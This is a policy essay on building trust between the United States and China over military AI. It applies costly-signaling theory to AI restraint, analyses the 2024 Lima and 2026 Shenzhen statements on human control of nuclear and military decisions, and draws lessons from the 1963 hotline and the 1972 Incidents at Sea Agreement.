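In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon identified two kinds of costly signal: tying hands, which makes a promise costly to break, and sinking costs, in which a government pays at once and cannot get the money back whatever it does next. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that this distinction combines two separate questions: whether the sender pays now or later, and whether the cost depends on its later conduct. The answers combine in four ways, which adds installment costs and reducible costs to Fearon's pair. Patell and Guest apply all four to AI. They note that *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, had already drawn on Quek's work.

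| Kind of cost | When the mover pays | An AI example | Is the step recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public promise to cut frontier training for 60 days, with outside auditors reporting any breach | Yes, if the promise lapses on a set date or when the rival is caught racing |
| Sunk costs | At once, in any case | Paying for a model-testing centre that both countries may use | Usually, though the money is gone |
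| Installment costs | Over time, in any case | Reserving a share of computing each month to monitor models | Yes, by stopping the payments |
| Reducible costs | At once, with a refund for keeping its word | Placing AI chips in a third country that may seize them after a breach | Yes, if the rules also return the chips when the rival cheats |

Quek compared the four in a survey experiment with 1,707 American adults. Each participant read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory and had attached a cost to the threat, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale of 10. Participants then rated, from 0 to 6, how likely the country was to carry out the threat.

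| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost made the threat more believable than no cost only when the cost was reducible. For the other three kinds of cost, the small drops between the first two columns could be due to chance. They also fit Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal makes people doubt the sender's will to do more.

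This is a modest point in favour of deposits for a government that wants a cheap and believable step. It is only modest because Quek tested threats rather than reassurances. His respondents also knew the exact price of each signal, whereas a Chinese analyst would have to estimate what an American deposit was worth to Washington.

### Which costs would deter an exploiter

Patell and Guest argue that sunk costs fail to prove sincerity in the case that worries rivals most, where one country may gain overwhelming power through AI. Suppose the rival will start a preventive war unless the leading country reassures it, and the leading country would lose *c* in that war. A restrained leading country would give up as much as *c* to avoid the war. An aggressive one would give up as much as *c* + *V*, where *V* is what it hopes to gain by using its power against the rival later. The aggressive country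 would therefore match any sacrifice the restrained one was willing to make. Installment costs have the same weakness, because the leading country incurs them however it behaves.

With tying hands, by contrast, even an aggressive leader would keep a promise if breaking it meant losing more than *V*. Both kinds of leader would then make the promise, so the rival would not learn which kind it faced, but it could still rely on the promise.

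A penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the United States gained by it. Foreign governments could punish the United States only while it still needed something from them.

With a deposit, a country that breaks its commitment can lose something valuable even if the breach outrages no one. Patell and Guest suggest housing a large number of American AI chips in a country over which Washington has little control. American companies would keep using the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its commitment. They call this idea speculative and far outside normal national security policy. Washington would need to decide how many chips to deposit and for how long, and a very powerful United States might try to take them back by force.

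A small version would suit a first step better because it would back a smaller promise. If the United States promised to cut frontier training by 20 per cent for 60 days, the deposit would only have to be worth more than the gain from secretly breaking that promise.

Whether an owner can recover its chips then depends on who decides that someone has cheated. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, once a participant reported significant non-performance to the UN Security Council, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A similar rule could release the chips when their owner reports that the rival has resumed racing, unless the host country finds the report false within a fixed time. Without a safeguard like this, either side could escape its commitment by inventing a breach.

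Spending on something a government wanted anyway is weak evidence, whichever kind of cost it involves. Patell and Guest make this point about research into getting models to follow their developers' instructions, which benefits the country that funds it. The same is true of the 2026 training pauses, which OpenAI and Anthropic made for their own security reasons, so Beijing could learn little from them about how the United States would treat China.

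A signal can also reveal more than its sender intends. Patell and Guest suggest that the Pentagon could reassure rivals by tightening oversight of secret weapons derived from AI, but they warn that announcing this might also convince those rivals that such weapons were coming. An incident channel or published test methods carry less of that risk.

### When power or intentions change

AI weakens costly signals in two ways, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem and the type-shift problem. Both concern how a government may change between making a promise and being in a position to break it.

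A power shift makes today's penalties too small. A billion dollars' worth of chips is a serious deposit now, but it might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had multiplied. Likewise, in the simplified two-round condition, if the exploiter's temptation in the second round rises from 4 to 40 and nothing else changes, the first step has to include at least 97.5 per cent of the stakes to expose the exploiter, up from 75 per cent.

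A type shift occurs when a government sincerely promises restraint and then changes its mind, or loses office to people who never agreed to it. Suppose a rival is certain of the present government's good faith, but sees a probability *q* that the other state will turn aggressive before it gains overwhelming power. If war now would do the rival harm *c*, and falling under the other state's domination would do it harm *L*, waiting is the better choice only while *q* is no greater than *c*/*L*. With invented values of 20 for *c* and 100 for *L*, the rival would tolerate at most a 20 per cent chance of such a shift.

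Chinese officials have recent reason to think that chance is fairly high, since the AI dialogue lapsed when President Trump took office. American officials may worry less about this with China because it has had one leader since 2012, though a leader can also change his mind. Patell and Guest see regular diplomacy as a partial remedy, because at each meeting the rival gets fresh evidence about the people now in charge.

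Both problems are much milder for an opening move. Nobody expects the balance of power to reverse during a 60-day training cut, and the officials who announce it will probably still be in office when it ends. The rival also doesn't have to become certain of anything. It may already doubt that AI can bring overwhelming power, or that the United States would gain that power first, and Patell and Guest argue that such doubts reduce how much reassurance it needs.

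### How real overtures were read

At the Geneva talks in May 2024, the Americans warned of runaway AI and the Chinese turned to export controls. Each side could easily interpret what it heard to fit the suspicions it already had.

To Beijing, an American warning about runaway AI was almost no evidence of American intentions, because the United States would give the same warning whether it sincerely feared an accident or wanted China to slow down while American companies kept their lead. Relaxing export controls would be more convincing, because a United States set on dominance would be very reluctant to do it. China may have brought up the controls as a way of asking for a more credible signal.

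China may also have brought up export controls to get better chips from a country whose worries it did not share. The American delegation could not tell from one meeting whether that was the motive. If a trustworthy Chinese government and an exploitative one were equally likely to bring up export controls, doing so should not have changed the Americans' view of which one they faced.

Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, distinguishes exchanges where states try to show that their goals are compatible from those where they use pressure to bargain. The Geneva talks seem to have been both, since the Americans were describing a shared danger while the Chinese were contesting a restriction the Americans had imposed on them. An opening step is more likely to be understood if the side taking it keeps it separate from whatever the two are already bargaining over.

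The same reasoning helps explain the Chinese suspicion of a trap that Jake Sullivan described. An equal limit on both countries would tend to preserve the lead of whichever was ahead, so an American government that cared only about winning might propose one. A step that the United States took first, and that slowed its own laboratories whether or not China followed, would be harder to explain as a trap.

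Private companies can make an official pause less believable. Patell and Guest cite research by Xiao (2025), which found that Chinese military researchers reacting to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's superhuman program for the board game Go, consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. If Chinese officials still think this way, a laboratory that races ahead during an official American pause will look to them like the government breaking its word, even if the government had no say in it.

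The model is weakest against the American suspicion that Beijing is racing in secret, because a signal works only if the other side can see whether the sender performed it. In the earlier example, only 20 per cent of exploiters would honestly take the step. If half of the others announced it and cheated unseen, Washington would see 60 per cent of exploiters apparently taking it. Its belief that Beijing was trustworthy would then rise from 0.3 to about 0.39, instead of to 0.66.

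Inspecting known laboratories would not remove this doubt, because a rival would also have to be confident there were no unknown ones. Patell and Guest say that might require tracking large amounts of computing across the whole country. Neither government is likely to permit such tracking as a first step.

Most steps that a rival can easily see, such as publishing test methods or naming officials to answer an incident line, would also be taken by a government that planned to exploit the other side's restraint. Steps that would hurt such a government, such as cutting back its best training runs, are hard to see from abroad. Placing chips under a third country's guard is an exception, because the host can count them and their owner would feel their loss. A government that is not ready to go that far can still begin with a visible step that gives up little, provided that it expects to persuade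 few officials in the rival government and does not take a polite reply as proof of good faith.

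## Agreeing a joint statement on human control of nuclear weapons

President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both leaders affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's own summary contained nearly the same sentence. The leaders signed no joint document, so the "Lima statement" consists of these two separately published sentences. The step was highly visible and required the two governments to give up very little.

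### How the sentence came about

In a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise to keep humans in control of every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to make a similar declaration.

China held back at first. When Sullivan announced the agreement (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024), a reporter pointed out that China had recently refused to sign a text from a meeting in Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches, and asked whether Beijing had changed its position. Sullivan would not speak for the Chinese and said only that the two sides now had an agreement they had not had at Woodside a year earlier. GZERO Media's *China says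 no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) also described months of reported resistance. China may have agreed because the Lima sentence requires less than the 2022 promise. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the actions that inform that decision.

The joint statement built on a Track II dialogue, meaning talks between non-officials on matters that officials cannot yet discuss. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy had held these talks since October 2019. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister for foreign affairs, and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, initially led the two teams, according to SCMP. The teams met in neutral countries, and two private foundations funded the talks. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that by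 the spring of 2024 the teams had agreed that humans must control, and be responsible for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

The teams also found that they were using the same words differently, so they began a glossary of terms such as "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". They listed side by side the definitions that each government's agencies had published, rather than negotiating shared ones.

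At an event in January 2025, Brookings (2025) noted with pride that Biden and Xi had endorsed a principle from these talks. The order of events is consistent with the principle having come from the talks but doesn't prove it, since Washington, London and Paris had been promoting a similar idea for two years. It is easier to believe the more modest claim that the talks let both sides try out the idea safely. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a participant, explains in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments keep "total deniability" over the experts' conclusions.

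The official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024 had no such preparation. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, calls them "shambolic" because the two delegations arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Before the Lima meeting, officials only had to agree on a few sentences.

### Comparing the two readouts

The White House put the nuclear sentence between two others on AI. In the first, the leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety. In the second, they stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

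China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) contains the nuclear sentence but neither of those points. A reader could have concluded that China had rejected them. About three and a half hours later, the ministry posted a spokesperson's summary, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which includes both. The delay may only mean that different offices wrote the two texts, but a single agreed document would have avoided the uncertainty.

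The clause on nuclear weapons does not mention AI in any of these versions, and only the surrounding text connects the two. An English report by the state news agency Xinhua, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), made the connection explicit by adding the words "instead of AI". The grammar of the Chinese text, as Han and Yang reported it for the same agency, allows either "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" or "maintain the decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons". The two readings hardly differ in practice, but such ambiguities could cause more trouble in a longer text.

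### What the sentence covers

The joint statement covers only the decision whether to use a nuclear weapon. It does not limit AI that detects incoming missiles, selects targets, or recommends a response to the president, and it does not cover conventional strikes.

Suppose an AI system watches satellite data for missile launches. It detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one in 10,000 days without an attack. The chance of a real attack on any day is one in a million. All three numbers are invented. One morning the system reports an attack. An adviser tells the president that the system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and the president, who has ten minutes to decide, orders a launch.

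A human made that decision, so the government could claim to have kept the Lima promise. But Bayes' rule gives the chance that the attack was real as

(0.000001 × 0.99) / (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.01

or about 1 per cent. Real attacks are so rare that nearly every alarm is false, even from a very good detector. The president had full control over the decision and almost no means of making it well.

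Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever an AI system recommends.

"Human control" is also vague. Military writers distinguish between systems with a human in the loop, who must approve each action, systems with a human on the loop, who watches and can intervene, and systems with no human in the loop. In his comment on Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua warns that a person nominally in or on the loop often does little more than give formal approval. A leader could also sign a standing order in peacetime for a machine to launch if certain conditions were met. Whether that counts as human control is debatable, because a human did make the decision, but months earlier and without knowing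 the circumstances of the launch.

The statement's omission of conventional weapons matters because they share equipment with nuclear ones. Sun notes that some missiles, bombers and satellite links serve both kinds of mission. Even if both governments left nuclear decisions to humans, an attack on one of those satellites by an autonomous conventional system might make the other side fear that a nuclear strike was coming.

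### What each side risked

Neither government stopped anything it was already doing by agreeing to the statement. At most, each gave up an option it might have wanted later. Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI.

Cheating would not gain a country much either. If China secretly let a machine order launches, it could respond to an attack a few minutes faster, or after its leaders were dead. But the arrangement would deter nobody while it stayed secret, and China would share the risk of an accidental war. Americans would be in more danger, but not because of their own promise, since the United States intended to keep humans in control anyway.

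The United States probably would not notice such a breach. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who also commented on Sisson's paper, observes that outsiders can hardly tell a drone or satellite that uses AI from one that does not. Giving outsiders enough access to check could expose weaknesses or invite spying. Nuclear command systems are even more secret, and an inspector who saw a human at the console would not know how much that person's approval mattered.

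Either president could back out of the Lima sentence by disowning it in a speech or by no longer repeating it. That makes the step easy to reverse, but agreeing to it is weak evidence of good faith, since a government that planned to exploit the other's restraint could have agreed just as easily.

### Did it open the subject?

The obvious criticism is that Biden and Xi ruled out something nobody wanted to do. Sullivan nearly conceded this, but argued that "you need to start somewhere". He saw a long-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field. He hoped for later work on nuclear risks and AI safety, but declined to predict any.

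A better reply to the criticism is that a ban is easiest to agree while nobody wants the thing it forbids. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, before either had stationed any there. Automated launch could become more tempting as AI speeds up the rest of warfare, and Liao says that China's armed forces already want AI to help them decide faster than their adversaries. But the Lima sentence would be hardest to keep once automated launch became tempting, and only habit and reputation would hold the two governments to it.

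Some Chinese scholars do see the Lima agreement as a foundation to build on. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, another commentator on Sisson's paper, calls it a valuable precedent because it showed that security rivalry need not prevent agreement on dangers to humanity's future. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun proposes asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle, and later extending it to other strategic weapons.

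But both scholars belong to the Track II dialogue, so they would be expected to value its main result. The official record is less encouraging. When a reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that the Trump administration would carry out the agreement, he answered, "No, obviously not." The Lima agreement gave later negotiators a precedent they could cite, but the government talks on AI then lapsed. After Trump and Xi met in Busan in 2025, both sides spoke of cooperating on AI, but they did not agree to start a new official dialogue until May 2026, after Mythos had alarmed them both.

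### The Shenzhen understanding

*‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Xi urged keeping AI under human control at the White House on 24 September 2026, while Trump resisted curbs on it. According to the Chinese readout, as reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the technology's misuse.

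Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a much wider principle than the one from Lima. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he first said a human should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes" and ruled out autonomous SI "for major military actions". He later said that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

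These versions differ a great deal. Many warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a human would be too slow. Taken literally, "any military decisions" would require both navies to switch off that mode. If the promise covers only the launch of major operations, they could keep using that mode and many other autonomous weapons. Bessent did not say what "major" meant. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported nine days after the summit that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

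The Chinese accounts are more general. Xinhua, as quoted by Rediff, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* summarises the Chinese readout at greater length and quotes the same appeal, with no mention of military decisions. Both describe a proposal by Xi, and neither reports that Trump accepted it. VOA found that no written statement released after the talks contained the understanding Bessent described.

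| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Use of nuclear weapons | "Any military decisions", or only major operations |
| Role of humans | Control | Involvement |
| American source | Written readout | Television interview |
| Chinese source | Written readout with nearly the same sentence | General appeal to keep AI under human control |

Bessent may have described the conversation accurately. Leaders often agree on things that their officials leave out of the summary, and Xi had been calling for human control of AI for months. But China could deny having made this promise without contradicting anything it had published, and an American who accused it of a breach could cite only Bessent's recollection. The Shenzhen understanding could restrain far more than the Lima one if both governments wrote it down, but it is weaker until they do.

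### Choices for a drafter

An official turning these two understandings into a joint statement would first have to choose its scope. The 2022 promise by the three Western powers covers both nuclear decisions and the actions that inform them. In the United States, Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have introduced a bill with similar scope. Such a broad statement would address the case of the president with ten minutes to decide, but it could also restrict useful software. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic, and wants both governments to weigh AI's possible benefits too.

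A narrower addition to the Lima sentence, that neither side will use nuclear weapons based on AI output alone, would deal with the worst of the problem. In the earlier example, suppose the president also had a radar that worked independently of the satellites, detected 99 per cent of attacks, and falsely showed missiles one time in 1,000. If the radar confirmed the alarm, the chance of a real attack would rise from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent. If it showed nothing, the chance would fall to about one in 10,000. The benefit depends on the two systems failing for different reasons, so a second AI trained on the same data would add much less.

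Kahl suggests two other extensions. Each side could pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command and communications. Both would give up more than they did in Lima, since such interference might be attractive in a war, but a breach would be hard to trace. Each could also promise that in peacetime encounters between their forces, such as when fighters intercept a patrol aircraft, no weapon will fire without a human's express authorisation. These encounters happen regularly, and a shot that broke the promise would at least be visible, although investigators might struggle to establish who or what had fired it.

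In the joint statement, "control" would be a stronger word than "involvement", which a person could satisfy by pressing a button when told to. "A human being will make the decision" is clearer than either, and a further clause could exclude standing orders that leave the launch to a machine. The Lima sentence mentions no technology, so the two governments could repeat it without settling whether to write "AI" or "super intelligence". A clause about machine output could refer to "automated systems" to avoid the same question. Translators should work on the Chinese and English versions together, using the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary.

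A short joint text published by both governments at the same time would be a clear improvement on both summits. It would not need a Senate vote, and it might be acceptable to a president who opposes international regulation of AI, since it would not restrict AI development. The United States could also act first by passing the Markey–Lieu bill. Repealing a law takes longer than disowning a readout. That would usually be a drawback in a first step, but it matters little here because the United States wants to keep humans in control whatever China does. A law would also reassure Chinese officials who saw the last agreement lose its American sponsors within two months.

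Follow-up is the hardest part to get right. Neither Lima readout set a date for further talks on AI, so the talks stopped without either side having to cancel a meeting. A new statement could name the officials responsible and the month of their first meeting. Hass advises settling the agenda before the meeting, and Sun has suggested a suitable first item, which is to examine each stage in the use of a nuclear weapon, from warning to launch, to find where AI would be most dangerous.

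Officials may hesitate to do this directly, since a detailed description of a warning system could show a rival how to deceive it. The Track II teams could draw up a generic list of stages from published documents, much as they built their glossary. Each government could then mark the stages it reserves for humans without describing its equipment.

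## Learning from the 1963 hotline and the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

The AI dialogue lapsed after Lima partly because no further meeting was scheduled. Two Cold War agreements gave American and Soviet officers and technicians regular joint work, which continued even when their leaders were on bad terms. The 1963 hotline let the leaders send each other urgent messages. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement set rules for warships and military aircraft that met on or over the high seas. Both agreements were cheap and protected each side from accidents.

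### Slow messages in October 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, the two leaders had no quick way of writing to each other. On 26 October 1962, Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy offering a way out, in which Soviet ships bound for Cuba would carry no arms if the United States promised not to invade the island. A messenger took the letter to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. (9:43 a.m. in Washington). The embassy had to translate it before cabling it, and the White House did not receive it until 9:15 p.m., eleven and a half hours after it reached the embassy, according to the heading on *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (Khrushchev, 1962).

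The delay also caused confusion. Khrushchev had sent U Thant, the acting UN secretary-general, a message that seemed to contradict the letter, and on 27 October Kennedy's advisers could not at first tell which came later.

Kennedy's answer went out at 8:05 p.m. that day. *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter* (Kennedy, 1962) records that his staff also gave it to the Soviet embassy and the press. This spread the text quickly but gave up any privacy. On 28 October, Kennedy replied to Moscow's broadcast message because the official text had not yet arrived. The White House released *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (Kennedy, 1962) at 4:35 p.m., 28 minutes before the State Department cabled it to Moscow.

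A direct line would have removed most of the first delay, but it would not have shortened the nearly 23 hours that Kennedy's government took, after Khrushchev's letter arrived, to decide what to say and send a reply.

### Building the hotline

*The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) traces the idea of a hotline to 1958, before the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the strategist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin suggested a direct link to American officials. In 1962 both governments included better communications in their plans for general disarmament, but the Soviet Union would not separate its proposal from the rest of its programme. That December the United States offered a set of small measures that the two countries could adopt singly or together (Atomic Archive, *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*). The hotline proposal was much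 easier to accept once it no longer depended on disarmament, and the two governments signed a memorandum on it the following June.

The hotline still exposed the Kennedy administration to political attack. The Republican Party's 1964 platform criticized the administration for opening a hotline to a sworn enemy before opening one to a proven friend.

The main text of the memorandum is only a few sentences long. It reserves the link for "time of emergency" without defining the term, and makes each government responsible for its own end and for delivering messages promptly to its leader. A technical annex, printed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), covers the equipment. Each country gave the other four sets of teleprinters, with spare parts for a year. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington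 in English, and the receiving side translated.

The two governments encrypted hotline messages with one-time tapes. A machine combined each character of a message with a random character from a punched tape, and a receiver with a matching tape reversed the operation. An eavesdropper could learn nothing from the encrypted text if both sides kept the tapes secret and never reused them. Each government made the tapes for its own messages and delivered copies through an embassy. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2024) notes that a Norwegian company built the machines for both ends, so neither superpower had to show the other its own cipher designs. Joint AI work needs the same precaution against capability leakage.

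The hotline's planners first considered a telephone. Simon and Simon explain that the planners chose text because a conversation could have led to hasty decisions, emotional outbursts and mistranslations. With a written message, a leader could consult advisers before answering.

Hotline messages could travel by a cable through London and Scandinavia or by a radio link through Tangier. Glenn Nordin, an early translator on the American side, said in *Hotline, now 50 years old, continues to promote dialog with Russians* (Vergun, 2013) that a Finnish farmer once cut the cable while ploughing. Operators at both ends tested the link every hour. For these tests, Nordin sent passages from a school geography book, which tested the machines without offending anyone.

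The two governments kept improving the link. In 1971 they agreed to add satellite circuits, which went into service in 1978, and in 1984 they agreed to add fax machines so that leaders could send maps. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement To Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* shows that the fax talks ran from August 1983 to July 1984, when relations between the superpowers were very tense. Telephone and email came later. By 2019, according to the U.S. Army's *Maintaining the 'Hotline'* (2019), the American standard for such systems was 99.99 per cent availability, which allows about 53 minutes of failure a year.

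### What leaders did with it in June 1967

The United States and the Soviet Union first made serious use of the hotline during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Simon and Simon count 19 messages between President Johnson and Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, from 5 to 10 June 1967.

The clearest success came on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked an American surveillance ship, the *Liberty*, killing 34 people. As American forces hurried toward the ship, Johnson assured Kosygin that they were not moving against Soviet ships, as eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool* recounts. Kosygin, who first learned of the attack from Johnson, passed the explanation on to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so.

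The hotline also helped end false reports in Soviet media that American aircraft had joined the fighting. Complaints through ordinary diplomats had achieved little. On 6 June Johnson complained to Kosygin directly and reminded him, "you know where our carriers are". Moscow asked its naval forces in the Mediterranean, which found that the Americans had taken no part, and Soviet media stopped making the accusation. But Kosygin never told Johnson the result, so American diplomats went on rebutting a charge that Moscow had already dropped.

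Other parts of the record are less reassuring. Neither Johnson nor Kosygin used the hotline between 12 May and 4 June, while the crisis was building and a war might still have been prevented. On 10 June Kosygin used it to threaten action, "including military", unless Israel stopped fighting. Six messages followed in a little over three hours. Johnson made no threat in return, and Israel was about to stop anyway. A Soviet intelligence officer had orders to sound out an American official over lunch about how Washington would respond to an intervention, but they met too late for the answer to matter.

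Simon and Simon conclude that the hotline was a poor channel for negotiating. On 6 June, Johnson's answer reached Moscow after the two countries' ambassadors in New York had begun the day's ceasefire talks. Kosygin's message that day had gone out about ten hours after the Soviet leadership decided on its contents. The governments took much longer to handle messages than the machines took to send them. The hotline also carried threats as readily as explanations, so a hotline is better regarded as a safeguard against certain misunderstandings than as evidence of goodwill.

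### Rules for ships that meet

American and Soviet forces had long harassed each other at sea. The Moscow Times' *Preventing War Step by Step* (2015) describes warships ramming one another and lasers that temporarily blinded aircrew. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. The 32-month wait fits Osgood's advice to persist when an offer goes unanswered. Incidents involving destroyers in April 1970 and October 1971 added urgency. The negotiators needed only two sessions of nine days each, which Smith, in *Incidents-at-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes to practical talks between naval staffs, away from political attention. The two navies' leaders signed the agreement in Moscow in May 1972.

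Its main provisions are simple enough for a captain to apply without calling home:

- Ships stay well clear of one another and do not disrupt the other side's formations.
- Surveillance ships keep far enough away not to endanger the ships they are watching.
- Nobody simulates an attack on the other side's ships, launches objects toward them or shines lights on their bridges.
- Pilots approach with "the greatest caution and prudence", and do not perform aerobatics over ships.
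- Ships use agreed signals when they manoeuvre close together, and warn others when submarines are exercising nearby.
- Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft.
- The two sides exchange information on incidents through their naval attachés, the officers posted to each other's capitals.

The signals let crews with no common language explain their actions. One of them, IR 1, means that a ship is doing oceanographic work, which an observer might otherwise mistake for a hostile manoeuvre.

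Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, classes the 1972 agreement's rules on manoeuvring as restraint. They limit what a captain may do, but neither navy gave up a ship, a weapon or a patrol. The agreement also avoided the hardest questions. It sets no minimum distances, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, and Smith notes that it leaves out encounters between submarines. The rules therefore work best where each side can see what the other is doing.

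### The annual review, and whether it worked

Delegations from the two navies met every year to review the past year's incidents. The practice nearly broke down in 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules eight times that April around the *Harlan County*, a landing ship sent to observe an exercise in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that American admirals considered postponing the May meeting by 90 days.

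A Pentagon lawyer, M. J. Cifrino, argued against postponing the review. He warned that the Soviets might claim a postponement breached the agreement and then demand to renegotiate it. He also argued that a spate of violations was a reason to hold the review, because it was the place to seek redress for them. The Americans went to Moscow on schedule but showed their anger at the Soviet government by declining the lavish outings that usually accompanied the talks. Their hosts were annoyed and repeatedly pointed out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan. For the next few years, the delegations met on what participants called a "saltines and seltzer" basis.

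In 1983 John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said that the Incidents at Sea Agreement had "worked very well". When the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at a review, the Soviets stopped it. After a Soviet complaint, the Americans changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers. Lehman's praise is more credible because he served in an administration deeply hostile to Moscow, though he was also judging an agreement that his own service had negotiated.

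Comparing the number of incidents before and after 1972 would not show whether the Incidents at Sea Agreement reduced them. Relations between the superpowers were improving in those years for other reasons, and captains may have behaved better simply because their governments wanted them to. Fewer encounters would also produce fewer incidents. Reporting could change too, since a navy that can complain at a yearly meeting has more reason to record minor offences, and this would hide some of the improvement. A fairer measure would be dangerous incidents per hundred close encounters, with danger defined the same way throughout.

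Lehman's examples are better evidence than a falling total would be, because in each case a complaint at a review led to a change in a particular practice. The rules did not end dangerous behaviour. Soviet ships bumped American ones in the Black Sea in 1988, and Russian attack aircraft flew low and close past the USS *Donald Cook* in 2016. But navies probably found the arrangement useful, since eleven other NATO members signed similar agreements with Moscow, by the count in the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*, and the American and Russian navies still held their review in July 2017.

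### The American and Chinese channels

In January 1998 the United States and China signed their own agreement on military safety at sea. It established a "consultation mechanism" for officers to discuss safety, but did not give captains a code of conduct like the one in the 1972 agreement.

On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died. The 24 American crew members made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for 11 days. American officials spent hours trying to reach a Chinese counterpart who would talk to them. The consultations were meetings to prepare for emergencies, so they were of little use during one.

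By 2023 the two defence ministries had a telephone link, but China refused a call when a crisis came that February. Beijing had already cancelled several military dialogues, including the maritime consultations, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022. On 4 February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, and US defence secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. Beijing refused, and its defence ministry said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a call. Regular military contacts resumed only after Biden and Xi met at Woodside that November.

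Freeman offers the best explanation for this silence. Under Xi, China has treated military communication as a benefit of good relations, so it often cuts contact or declines to use hotlines during a crisis. It reopens talks on such channels when it wants relations to improve. Washington needs a channel most when relations are worst, which is also when closing it has the most political effect for Beijing.

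Officials may also be silent because nobody has yet told them what to say. Kosygin's message waited ten hours in June 1967, which suggests how slowly a collective leadership can act even when it wants to communicate. A Chinese officer who answered an American call before the leadership had settled its position would be taking a serious personal risk.

American and Soviet ships met in many seas, and each navy watched the other, whereas American and Chinese forces mostly meet near China. Rules that make those encounters safer also make it easier for the United States to continue the surveillance flights that China wants to end, so Beijing may see some value in leaving the encounters dangerous. Freeman notes that the two countries have arrangements for encounters at sea and in the air, and that China has often disregarded them.

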